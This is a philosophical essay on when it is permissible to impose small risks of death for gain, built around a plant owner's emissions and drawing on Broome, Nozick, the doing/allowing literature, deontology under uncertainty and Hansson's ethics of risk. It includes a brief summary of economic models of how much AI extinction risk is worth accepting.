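Broome thinks this takes advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal if untreated, and its laboratory will have the diagnostic results tomorrow. People who then learn they have the disease will accept no sum for the closure. Today everyone has only a chance of having it and will accept a modest payment, so the closure can pass if the government acts before the results arrive. If the names are already in a sealed box, the closure passes as long as the patients don't learn them, even if the government reads the names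 itself.

In another of Broome's cases, one project will kill a single known person and another will kill a thousand people whom nobody can identify. In a country of 50 million, the second project would give each person a 1 in 50,000 risk, for which they would want about $200 at the prices used here. The total is finite, at $10 billion, so Mishan's method favors killing the thousand. Broome adds that people may ignore a risk as small as 1 in 10 million. A project that killed five people at random in the same country would then require no compensation.

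Broome argues directly that if a project is justified because compensation leaves nobody worse off, that justification cannot apply once somebody has died of it. The government does not know who will die, but it knows that person would have refused every offer had they known they would die. A payment of $100 may satisfy every neighbour of the plant beforehand, and one of them may still die. The plant differs a little from Broome's cases, in which the deaths are certain, because there is a 37 percent chance that none of the neighbours dies. There is still a 63 percent chance of a loss that no payment can make good.

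Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, concedes part of this. Wolff quotes it as warning against confusing the official figure with the compensation appropriate to the loss of a real person's life.

The claim that the cost is infinite depends on ignoring bequests. A parent might accept death in exchange for a large enough sum for her children, and then her price would be finite. But there is no reason to think it would be near $10 million, and many people would still refuse any sum.

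Broome thinks it absurd to automatically reject a project that would spare millions of people great suffering but was bound to kill someone. He compares money with roses. No number of roses would compensate people for a major loss, so an analyst who measured everything in roses would find infinite costs everywhere, even though many of the projects would be good. The compensation test can show that a project should go ahead when the gainers pay and nobody is left worse off, but it can never show that a project should be rejected. The test therefore cannot establish whether the owner's plan is right or wrong.

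### Judging a risk before anyone knows who will die

Mishan had already defended his method. He wrote that economists accept each person as the best judge of her own interest, so if she is indifferent between her present position and the risk plus a sum of money, that sum is the cost of exposing her to the risk. She may misjudge the odds, but she chose the sum knowing that her information was limited. Broome replies that even if she estimates the odds accurately, she is still ignorant in one way, because a probability doesn't tell her whether she is going to die.

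That reply proves too much, since people make every decision with some ignorance of this kind. An economist can also deal with several of Broome's cases by requiring the government to open the box, tell the patients and wait a day for the results. The remaining case is the choice between one known victim and a thousand unknown ones, where the method gives a terrible answer even though nobody is hiding anything.

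The standard model shows where the trouble comes from. Every row of this table has one expected death, among people with $1 million each.

| People at risk | Risk to each | Total they would demand to bear it | Total they would pay to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10.1 million | $9.95 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | $10.6 million | $9.5 million |
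| 10 | 1 in 10 | $20.4 million | $6.3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | $44 billion | $2.0 million |
| 1 | Certain | No finite sum | $1.0 million |

Suppose a medical test shows that the plant's fumes can harm only ten of the neighbours, each of whom has a 1 in 10 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths has not changed, but those ten would demand $20.4 million, which is more than the owner's $12 million. Without the medical test, the $12 million would have been enough to compensate everyone at risk.

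*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, describes the same effect in general terms. Information about who faces the higher risk changes the sum of people's payments but not their total expected utility. That suggests the fault lies in adding up payments, and that an official could judge risks by people's prospects without running into the problems Broome raises.

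By 2022 Broome himself had adopted a similar view. His lecture holds that a risk is bad because of the death it may lead to, so its badness is proportional to the probability of that death. On this view, fairness aside, a 1 in 10,000 risk to each of 10,000 similar people is as bad as certain death for one of them.

Broome thinks fairness favours spreading a risk over many people. In 1982 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board reached a similar conclusion by adding up the payments people demand for bearing risk. It much preferred a given number of deaths from radiation leaks to be scattered across the country rather than concentrated near the nuclear plant. Broome considers the agreement a coincidence, because those payments rise faster than the risk for reasons unrelated to fairness.

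If Broome's later approach is right, the owner has to show that $12 million will do more good in his hands than the rest of one neighbour's life would do for her. That requires comparing one person's good with another's, which the potential compensation test was supposed to avoid. It is also harder to show if the owner is already rich, because another $12 million will improve his life much less than it would the lives of people with little.

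Another ex ante reply does not depend on adding up gains and losses across people. Suppose every neighbour understands the risk and would rather have it together with $120 than have neither. Anyone who forbids the deal for the sake of the neighbour who will die leaves all of them worse off in their own judgement. People make similar bargains for themselves when they drive across town to save a few dollars, and a fatal crash does not prove that the trip was foolish. Broome can rightly say that one neighbour is mistaken about her interests, but because nobody knows which one, she could act on this only if every neighbour refused the deal in case she was the one who would die.

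People may not stand by such choices later. The economists Gould and Thaler find a conflict between what a society prefers before anyone knows who will be sick and what it prefers afterwards, even if everyone knows in advance how many will be sick. Still, this reply seems acceptable where people have actually accepted the deal. It does not defend an owner who has neither paid his neighbours nor asked for their consent.

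### If the owner pays

Now suppose the owner posts each neighbour a cheque for $100 and starts the new process the same day. The philosopher Robert Nozick discusses such acts in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures a line around each person, drawn on John Locke's view by her natural rights, and considers whether others may cross it without her consent if they compensate her. He counts her as fully compensated if the payment leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act.

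Given Broome's argument, a neighbour who dies does not count as compensated under this definition. The cheque can at most compensate her for her exposure to the risk. But Nozick doubts that compensation is enough even where it is possible.

Part of the difficulty is practical, because many people will take the chance if they have to pay only when caught. Nozick writes the gain from a crossing as G and the chance of being caught as p. A person who is caught faces compensation C, the distress of arrest and trial D, and the expenses of the case E. The prospects for deterrence are poor if p × (C + D + E) is less than (1 − p) × G. An illness from the plant's fumes may look like the same illness from any other cause, so p could be small. With a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay $10 million, and ignoring D and E, the owner would weigh an expected cost of $1 million against an expected gain of $10.8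 million. Paying compensation in advance removes this problem but leaves two others.

One problem is how the gain is divided. A cheque for exactly $100 leaves each neighbour as well off as before, while the owner keeps $2 million that exists only because the neighbours bear the risk. If the owner had needed their agreement, each could have demanded as much as $120. A rule that let people impose risks without consent, as long as they paid full compensation, would give them the whole surplus.

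Compensating only the people who are injured also leaves other people uncompensated for their fear. Someone who hears that a man may break her arm next month, and will pay her in full if he does, will still spend the month afraid. If he injures someone else instead, nobody pays her for that fear. Nozick takes this as a reason to prohibit such acts outright, since a system that allowed assaults as long as the victims were compensated would frighten many people who never received compensation.

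Nozick does not want to prohibit every act that crosses the boundary of another person's rights without prior consent, because people cause accidents, cannot always tell beforehand whom they will affect, and may find that reaching an agreement costs more than the act is worth. He also accepts that a high enough probability of harm, even short of certainty, justifies stopping someone before the harm occurs.

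This scheme is hard to apply to a risk spread over many people. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not frighten any of the neighbours, and then the argument from fear gives no reason to stop the owner. A hundred such plants might frighten them all. Nozick recognizes that a set of acts can cause fear when no single act would, and that banning every one of them would be stricter than necessary. He also doubts that the natural-rights tradition has a principled way to decide which probabilities are too high. So his reasons for prohibition are weakest for small risks to unidentified people, which is where the VSL is most accurate.

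Nozick sometimes requires people who forbid a risk to pay compensation too. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he holds that the dominant protection agency in a society without a state may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights, because doing so creates danger and fear, but must compensate them. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of the state, which includes this claim, fails at every step. The objections to treating compensation as a justification for imposing a risk do not depend on that defence.

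### Payment without consent

Nozick writes that "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." Compensation does not replace that consent. The man who takes a bicycle without asking does not put things right by leaving $100 on the doorstep. Similarly, the owner's cheque may make up for the neighbour's loss, but she may still object that he never asked her.

People can also consent to a risk without being paid, as a neighbour might if her son works at the plant. She would have no grounds to complain later that the owner hadn't paid her, provided he had told her the truth about the danger and she could have refused. Someone who buys a house at a discount beside a plant that is already running, and knows the reason for the discount, has arguably both consented and been paid, much like the worker with the dangerous job.

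Cashing the compensation cheque is poor evidence that the neighbour agreed to the risk. Once the process is running, she bears the risk whether or not she takes the money, so she may as well take it. The owner would learn more by making the offer before starting the process and promising to drop the plan if she refused.

Requiring consent would let any one of the 100,000 neighbours stop the plant, whether she sincerely objected to any increase in danger or was holding out for a million dollars. If every small risk needed the agreement of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive a car or light a stove. So the lack of consent cannot by itself show that the owner acts wrongly. But he does need some justification other than a bargain, and neither the $2 million he could spare nor the cheque provides one.

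### When the same people gain and bear the risk

Some of these problems matter less when the people who gain are also the people at risk. The economist Charles Jones assumes they are in two papers on AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) studies how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people grow richer, the best choice can be to use it for only 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

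Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a $10 million value of life to estimate how much to spend on prevention. Under his main assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them.

In the growth model, everyone shares both the gains and the danger, and the spending model has a single representative person. The results therefore describe what identical people would choose for themselves. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble than richer ones, so a real population would disagree about whether to take the risk. He also says that the AI labs' actions have huge externalities (effects on people outside the labs). His models do not show that a lab may impose risks on those people.

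## How the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to small risks

Few would say that the authority wronged the 100,000 people it left at risk when it declined its programme, even though it neither paid them nor asked for their consent. The plant's owner can therefore claim that he does nothing worse, since the numbers are the same. Many philosophers would answer that he does harm, whereas the authority only allows it.

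### Three accounts of the difference

People easily confuse doing harm with intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that a driver who unknowingly runs someone over kills her without intending to, while a man who lets a child drown to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but does not kill. Doing harm doesn't require certainty either. A poisoner whose doses had a 20 percent chance of failing has still killed his victim if she dies of them. So neither the owner's lack of ill will nor the small size of each neighbour's risk shows that he merely allowed harm.

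According to Philippa Foot, someone does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. Someone who fails to stop the sequence, or who removes an obstacle in its way, only allows harm. In one of her cases, a judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people by framing and executing an innocent man. Foot thought he must not, because he would be killing one person, whereas otherwise he would only be allowing five to die. She argued that people's right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than their right to be helped. The owner starts a new sequence, which runs from his process through the air to his neighbours' lungs, while the authority fails to stop one already under way.

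Warren Quinn asked instead whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act, and he counted what some objects do as the person's own action. Suppose a man is riding a train to save people who are drowning. He sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train, but he lets it run on so that he can reach the drowning people. Quinn thought the man kills the person on the track, because the train is taking him where he wants to go. The plant's machinery serves its owner's purposes in the same way, so on Quinn's view the owner would be doing harm even if he never touched a valve.

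Fiona Woollard tried to specify what belongs to one of Foot's sequences. If Bob pushes a boulder down a hill and it crushes Victor, an unbroken chain of events leads from Bob to Victor. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob fails to block it, the missing obstacle is normally just a condition that lets the sequence continue. Woollard makes an exception for obstacles that belong to the victim, so someone who removes one does harm. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. Her account does cover the plant, because its fumes form the kind of chain she describes.

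### Why causing a death might be harder to justify

Quinn defended the distinction on the ground that a person's body is his own. If others were permitted to injure or kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his own wishes would never decide the matter, and Quinn concluded that his body would really belong to the community. The owner treats his neighbours this way, because he will expose them to the risk if his plan is worth more than $10 million and spare them if it is worth less, whatever they want.

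Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that people need some strong rights, not that those rights must be against interference. She thinks a morality that gave special protection to the upper half of the body would have no worse a rationale. Woollard tries to answer the objection by arguing that a person's body and belongings are not fully hers if other people may damage them or if she must put them at the service of anyone who needs them. She therefore needs both a constraint against others harming her and some freedom to let harm happen. That freedom explains why a private person may refuse to spend $12 million on the safety of strangers, though philosophers disagree about whether a government can claim it too.

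A version of the trolley problem shows that equal numbers of deaths don't make two acts morally equivalent. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and many people think he may divert it. The philosopher Frances Kamm puts five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin, but Kamm thinks he clearly has to leave the trolley alone. The owner has less excuse than this bystander, because nobody dies of his process if he leaves it unchanged.

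James Rachels argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In his best-known pair of cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds him already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad. Quinn could accept this, because his claim was about how good a reason each act needs, and neither man had a good reason. He gave the example of the right to keep people out of one's home, which the police can override more easily than an ordinary citizen can, though an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a burglar.

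Shelly Kagan, one of the main critics of the distinction, also rejected Rachels's inference, since a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in another. He argues instead that nobody can define the distinction so that it both sorts cases as people ordinarily do and matters morally. On one definition, a person merely allows a death if it would have happened even if he had never existed. A king who lets his starving younger brother die then counts as killing him, because without the king the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten. On another definition, a person kills someone if the death would not have happened had he acted differently. Someone who watches a swimmer drown instead of saving her then counts as killing her. Under this second definition, there is no difference between the authority and the owner.

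Jonathan Bennett, another critic, thought that people condemn killing more than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. Most of the things a person could do at a given moment will kill nobody, whereas saving someone takes a particular effort. When killing and letting die are equally hard to avoid, Bennett saw no moral difference between them. Preventing the expected death costs $12 million in both of our cases, so the effort involved can't explain why the owner would need a better reason than the authority. Anyone who still thinks the owner does has to rely on something like Quinn's argument.

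Foot, Quinn and Woollard disagree about unusual cases, but each would count the plant's owner as doing harm and the authority as allowing it. Kagan's challenge does not make the plant hard to classify, but it does leave someone who rejects the idea that people's bodies belong to them with little reason to accept the distinction.

### What a constraint forbids when nobody knows who will die

There is a 37 percent chance that the plant will kill nobody, so the owner can't decide what to do from a constraint against killing alone. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers what an absolute constraint, one that no benefit can override, could require of acts that only might kill.

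If a constraint against killing forbids any act that might kill an innocent person, it forbids almost everything, including driving a friend to the airport. Huemer gives the example of criminal punishment. A court that must never risk punishing an innocent person can't punish anyone, because no defendant's guilt is ever completely certain. If the constraint forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it almost never applies.

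The remaining option is to forbid acts whose chance of killing exceeds some limit. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for this view. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman may shoot a skier who means to kill but must never shoot one who doesn't know he will cause an avalanche, and he can't tell which kind either skier is. Suppose he may run at most a 10 percent risk of shooting an innocent skier, and each skier has an independent 6 percent chance of being innocent. He may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 percent. If he judges each shot separately to avoid this result, he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a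 single bullet that passes through both.

The owner could exploit this problem by splitting the change into smaller acts. Suppose the rule forbids any act with more than a 1 percent chance of killing someone. Changing his whole process at once has a 63 percent chance, so the rule forbids it. But if the plant has 100 chimneys, each affecting a different 1,000 neighbours, converting one chimney has a 0.995 percent chance of killing someone, which the rule allows. He could convert one chimney a day, and after 100 days his neighbours would face the same risk as if he had converted them all at once.

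Huemer shows that applying the limit to the whole series would have absurd results in the courts. Even with a very cautious standard of proof, courts will almost certainly convict some innocent people over millions of trials, so the limit would rule out criminal justice in any large society. If the limit applied to each person's own acts taken together, jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of being innocent might need stronger proof of guilt than new jurors would.

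Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that constraints protect individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk each individual faces. Each skier can complain only about his own 6 percent risk, so the marksman may shoot both. On this view, the owner gains nothing by converting the chimneys one at a time. If nobody may impose more than a 1 in 10,000 risk on any one person, the 1 in 100,000 risk he imposes on each neighbour is already acceptable. It would still be acceptable if he had 10 million neighbours and expected to kill 100 of them, whereas exposing one person to a 1 in 9,000 risk would not.

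Huemer gives a more extreme example. A soldier can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. He can also end it by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying that city, which will kill a million civilians. If the limit is a 10 percent risk to each person, he may destroy the city but may not shoot the brother.

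It is also hard to explain why the limit should be 1 percent rather than 2. Tarsney (2018) tries to derive a limit in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. (Deontologists are philosophers who believe in constraints.) In his example, a man has a ticket for a game but thinks he may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise matters more than any game, and breaking one is worse than missing any game, then he ought to paint if there is a 50 percent chance that he promised. This is because painting is at least as likely as going to the game to achieve any given level of result, and more likely to achieve some levels. Tarsney calls this stochastic dominance.

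If refraining from a killing counts like keeping a promise, the owner should leave his process alone, because the chance of a death is 63 percent, which is above 50. With 60,000 neighbours, the chance would be only 45 percent, and the argument would not rule out changing the process. But it would not rule out shooting at a stranger for fun with a 45 percent chance of killing her either. A 50 percent limit is therefore a poor one for killing, whether or not it suits promises.

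Some philosophers still defend absolute constraints. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that a theory can put some considerations above all others and still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Chad Lee-Stronach, for example, combines such priorities with a rule for ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. This approach would permit driving. Whether it would permit the plant depends on whether one considers the 1 in 100,000 risk to each neighbour or the 63 percent chance that somebody dies.

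### Giving extra weight to harm one causes

Huemer prefers to give up absolute constraints. If the reason against an act that is certain to kill someone has a finite weight W, the reason against an act with probability p of killing someone has weight p × W. A deontologist can then make W larger for causing a death than for failing to prevent one.

Suppose causing a death counts twice as heavily as failing to prevent one. The programme's one expected death still counts as $10 million, so the authority may decline to spend $12 million preventing it. The plant's one expected death counts as $20 million, so the owner's $12 million gain is too small to justify it. A person can therefore consistently accept the authority's decision and reject the owner's plan while using the same VSL in both cases.

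Splitting the risk doesn't help the owner here, because each chimney brings him $120,000 but adds 0.01 expected deaths, which count as $200,000. But an ordinary drive is easy to justify. If it has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian, that risk counts as 10 cents at the standard value and 20 cents when doubled.

| Rule | An ordinary drive | The plant converted at once | The plant converted chimney by chimney |
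|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of killing anyone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| At most a 1 percent chance of killing someone, per act | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| At most a 1 in 10,000 risk to any one person | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deaths caused count double | Allowed if worth more than 20 cents | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a broader approach of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, he thinks deontologists can use expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, if they modify it substantially. For example, the theory has to leave people free to do less than what would be best overall. Lazar and Lee-Stronach have also shown how even an absolute constraint might fit this approach. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −1,000,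 and saving any number of lives counts for at most 100. Then saving lives can never justify killing someone for certain, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10 percent risk of killing someone. If the same ceiling applied to the owner's profits, no gain would be large enough to justify his 63 percent risk, while ordinary driving would still be acceptable. One problem with the ceiling is that someone who has nearly reached it becomes extremely cautious, because they have almost nothing more to gain.

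Tarsney thinks that deontologists who calculate expected values like this give up most of what made their view distinctive. The complaint has some force against a weight of 2, since an owner with $21 million to gain could go ahead. The calculation may also leave out a wrong that no weight on deaths would capture, because it lies partly in the risk itself. Even if the owner converts his plant and nobody dies, a deontologist might say that he wronged his neighbours by recklessly endangering them.

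Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a different problem, about the distant future. A drive to the shops can delay a stranger, who then meets different people, and over the years this may lead to some deaths and prevent others. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that Mogensen and MacAskill reject the reply that these deaths cancel out if nobody can foresee them, because they think doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. If a death we cause counts twice as much as a death we prevent, everyone should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh answers that the constraint against doing harm applies to acts that increase someone's risk as judged beforehand. The drive's remote effects don't increase anyone's risk in this sense, whereas the plant increases it for 100,000 people.

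### How large a gain could override the constraint

Many deontologists accept that violating a constraint is permissible when doing so would achieve enough good or prevent enough harm. This view is called threshold deontology. The threshold is an amount of good or harm, rather than a probability. For instance, a threshold deontologist might hold that torturing one person is wrong if it saves two lives but permissible if it saves a thousand.

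Waisman applies the idea to a plant like ours. Suppose a company exposes 100,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 risk each to make a vaccine that will save 1,000 people from a deadly disease. He finds it at least arguable that the company may do this. But he notes that most industries, such as power generation or cement, do not prevent deaths so directly, and he doubts that their other benefits override the constraint so easily.

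If the threshold for killing one person is saving 1,000 lives, then killing has 1,000 times the weight of letting someone die. At that weight, the plant's one expected death counts as $10 billion, and the owner is far from justified in imposing the risk. But the drive with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian counts as $100, which is more than most trips to the cinema are worth. So if the weight is the same for small risks as for certain killings, either it is far below 1,000 or something else makes ordinary driving permissible. The obvious candidate is that drivers expose one another to much the same risk, which isn't true of the owner and his neighbours.

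The kind of gain also matters. Suppose the owner promised his $12 million to the authority, which would use it to improve three road junctions and prevent three expected deaths. If deaths caused count double, his plan passes, because three deaths prevented count as $30 million and one death caused counts as $20 million. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, it fails. People who think the bystander may divert the trolley to save five might also approve of the owner's plan. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced that bystander, later decided that he may not divert it. She argued that few people would divert the trolley onto themselves, and that anyone unwilling to do that has no right to divert it onto a stranger. Similarly, the neighbours could ask whether the owner would move his family next to the plant. William Fitzpatrick replies to Thomson that people can't be morally required to make such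 an extreme sacrifice, but the reasons for keeping the number of deaths down remain. His reply would help the owner only if the money went to saving lives.

### Withholding and removing protection

The plant is a clear case of doing harm, but many safety decisions are harder to classify. Suppose a manufacturer sells a gas heater without a cheap valve that would stop it from leaking. The gas comes from his heater, so on Foot's account he started the sequence that leads to his customers' deaths. Leaving out the valve is an omission, but Foot noted that an omission can be a way of doing something, as when an actor spoils a performance by not turning up. The manufacturer could more plausibly say that he merely failed to protect his customers if he had left out an alarm that detects fires starting elsewhere in the house, because his heater doesn't cause those fires. Customers who knew that the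 valve was missing may also have agreed to the risk, which the plant's neighbours never did.

Philosophers disagree more about removing a barrier to harm. Foot classed it as allowing harm, and Samuel Rickless agrees. Quinn and Bennett classed it as doing harm, because the person acts. Neither rule fits every case. Someone who agrees to give money to a starving village and then cancels the transfer seems only to let the villagers die. But if a man jumps from a burning building and his enemy pulls away the firefighters' net, the enemy seems to kill him. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Jonathan Schaffer points out that many guns fire because the trigger removes a barrier inside them, and shooting someone dead is certainly killing.

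Jeff McMahan's solution is that a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or hasn't yet started to work. In every other case, he does harm. Suppose the plant's owner built a wall that keeps a river away from his neighbours' houses. If the protection depends on pumps that he pays for, and he stops paying, he allows the flood. If the wall has held back the river for years without his help and he knocks it down to sell the land, he does harm. If the town built the wall, he does harm by knocking it down, even if it needs upkeep or hasn't yet started to work.

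This seems right to me for the wall that the town built, but less clearly right for the owner's own wall. — 

His neighbours may have bought their houses because the wall was there, and they would then be worse off than if he had never built it.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category, which they call enabling harm. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Under the weights above, enabling a death might count one and a half times, or $15 million. But an owner who takes a filter off his own chimney gets the full weight for doing harm, because the fumes it held back are his.

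Ending a rescue service is usually closer to allowing harm. If a charity runs a lifeboat and can no longer afford the crew, its withdrawal is a case of allowing harm under McMahan's test, because the charity provided the boat and the service depends on its continuing effort. But if local fishermen sold their own rescue boat because the charity had promised to stay, the charity owes them at least enough notice to replace it.

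Suppose the owner converts his plant in good faith, learns a year later that the fumes can kill, and could fit a filter for $12 million. He would say that, like the authority, he is now deciding whether to pay to remove an existing risk. Philosophers have discussed a similar case, in which a woman has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Nathan Hanna argues that she has to warn him even if she could use the time to save five other people from drowning, so failing to warn him is worse than just allowing a death. But she may not drive over an innocent person who is blocking the road, even to warn five people she has poisoned, so failing to warn isn't as bad as killing. The woman meant to kill and the owner did not, which may weaken the comparison. Still, it suggests that he owes his neighbours more than the authority owed the people it left at risk, even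 though both risks already exist.

### Whether the distinction is a bias

Some psychologists think it is often a mistake to prefer harmful omissions to harmful acts. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They asked how high the vaccine's death rate could be before people would refuse it for their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, and the average among those who were reluctant was about 5. These people were counting a death from the vaccine about twice as heavily as a death from the flu, the same weight used for the plant.

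People became even more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine was dangerous only to a particular group of children and no test was available to identify them, although the overall risk was the same. Ritov and Baron treated the reluctance as omission bias, in which people apply the distinction between acts and omissions where it is irrelevant.

Later results were mixed. In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that flaws in the earlier questions had produced much of the apparent bias in vaccination decisions, and they found little evidence of it in their own experiments. For example, if the answers on a scale stop at the death rate of the disease, careless answers can only make people look too reluctant to vaccinate. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new experiments and maintained that the bias exists, though its strength varies from person to person. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu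 Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman pooled 21 samples and found a moderate average effect, with a wide margin of error. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

Some critics doubt the distinction more generally because of an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people chose between two plans for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22 percent did. The critics suggest that people may condemn killing more than letting die only because killing looks like a loss and letting die looks like a missed gain. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital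 for an antidote they will soon need, and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person blocking the road. Running that person over still seems wrong.

The vaccination experiments are better evidence of a mistake, because the same child faces both risks. A vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 children still halves her chance of dying, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. Quinn's argument gives a parent no reason to refuse it, since the child would presumably want the lower risk. The plant doesn't reduce any other risk to its neighbours, so they could be right to object to the fumes even if parents are wrong to refuse the vaccine.

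## When it is permissible to impose a small risk of death for gain

The plant's neighbours probably drive cars and heat their houses, which exposes other people to small risks of death. If it were always wrong to endanger someone without her consent, they would have to give up these activities too. Anyone who objects to the owner's new process but not to driving therefore has to explain which risks people may impose on one another.

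### A right against risk

Some philosophers think that people have a right against being put at risk, as well as a right against being harmed. Judith Jarvis Thomson formulated this claim in 1990 as the Risk Thesis, and David McCarthy defended it in 1997. John Oberdiek bases the right on autonomy. In a passage that Waisman quotes, he says that someone who impermissibly imposes a risk wields power over another person without authority. Similarly, someone who sets traps in a field takes safe paths away from the people who walk there, even if no one steps in a trap.

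The right not to be exposed to a risk of death can't be absolute. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that he may drive in a town even though this raises its residents' chances of being killed by him. Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition could say at what probability such a right lapses, because the tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain to occur and counts stealing even a pin as a violation. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but he still thinks the probability limit would have to come from outside a theory of rights.

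Hansson concludes that the right is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it. He calls the task of finding out what overrides it the exemption problem. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that few philosophers have tackled this problem and that their answers are still only sketches. Hansson adds that an overridden right need not be cancelled altogether. Someone who is permitted to impose a risk might therefore still owe the people who bear it something, such as precautions or compensation.

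### Exchanging risks

Hansson first addresses the exemption problem with a simple rule that permits a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it, whoever receives the benefit. The plant's owner relies on this rule, and Hansson rejects it because it lets one person endanger another for his own gain. He then considers requiring that the benefit go to the person at risk. This would protect the plant's neighbours, but it would also let a resident of Stockholm stop strangers from driving there, since their trips are of no use to her.

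The residents would be better off if they permitted one another to drive. Each would endanger the others, but all of them could travel more easily, and each would presumably gain more than she lost. In Waisman's view, this arrangement is justified both because the drivers have implicitly agreed to waive their rights against one another and because the practice makes each of them better off. He thinks the agreement could justify the risks even if the practice turned out not to benefit the drivers.

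Most industrial risks aren't mutual. A fisherman whose risk of heart disease is raised by lead from a power station in his catch has no right to impose the same risk on the station's owners. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange different kinds of risk. In his example, a factory near your home endangers you slightly while making a product that you don't use but someone far away does. That person is endangered by a factory near their own home, which makes a product you use. Hansson's revised rule permits a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

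This version has a gap too. It permits a system in which one class does all the dangerous work and another lives in safety, because the system works to everyone's advantage if the workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires the system to be equitable.

He later refined the principle in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), in a passage Waisman quotes. The exposure must be part of a practice that persistently seeks justice and works to the exposed person's advantage, and she must in fact accept the practice by using its advantages. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify it. Under this last condition, the plant's 100,000 neighbours could all have access to the emissions data and a vote on where the chimneys go, but not a veto, because if each of them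 had one, the plant would probably never run.

The principle separates two situations that look the same in a cost-benefit analysis because the totals per plant are equal. Suppose everybody in a country lived near one plant like the owner's and held an equal share in all the plants. If every plant changed its process, each person would receive $120 and bear a risk that costs her $100, leaving her $20 better off. In the original case, the owner keeps the whole $12 million and each neighbour is $100 worse off, so the change does not benefit the people at risk.

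Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes that analysts first ask who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, and then look for troubling combinations of these roles. The plant has an obvious one, since the owner decides and benefits while his neighbours are only exposed.

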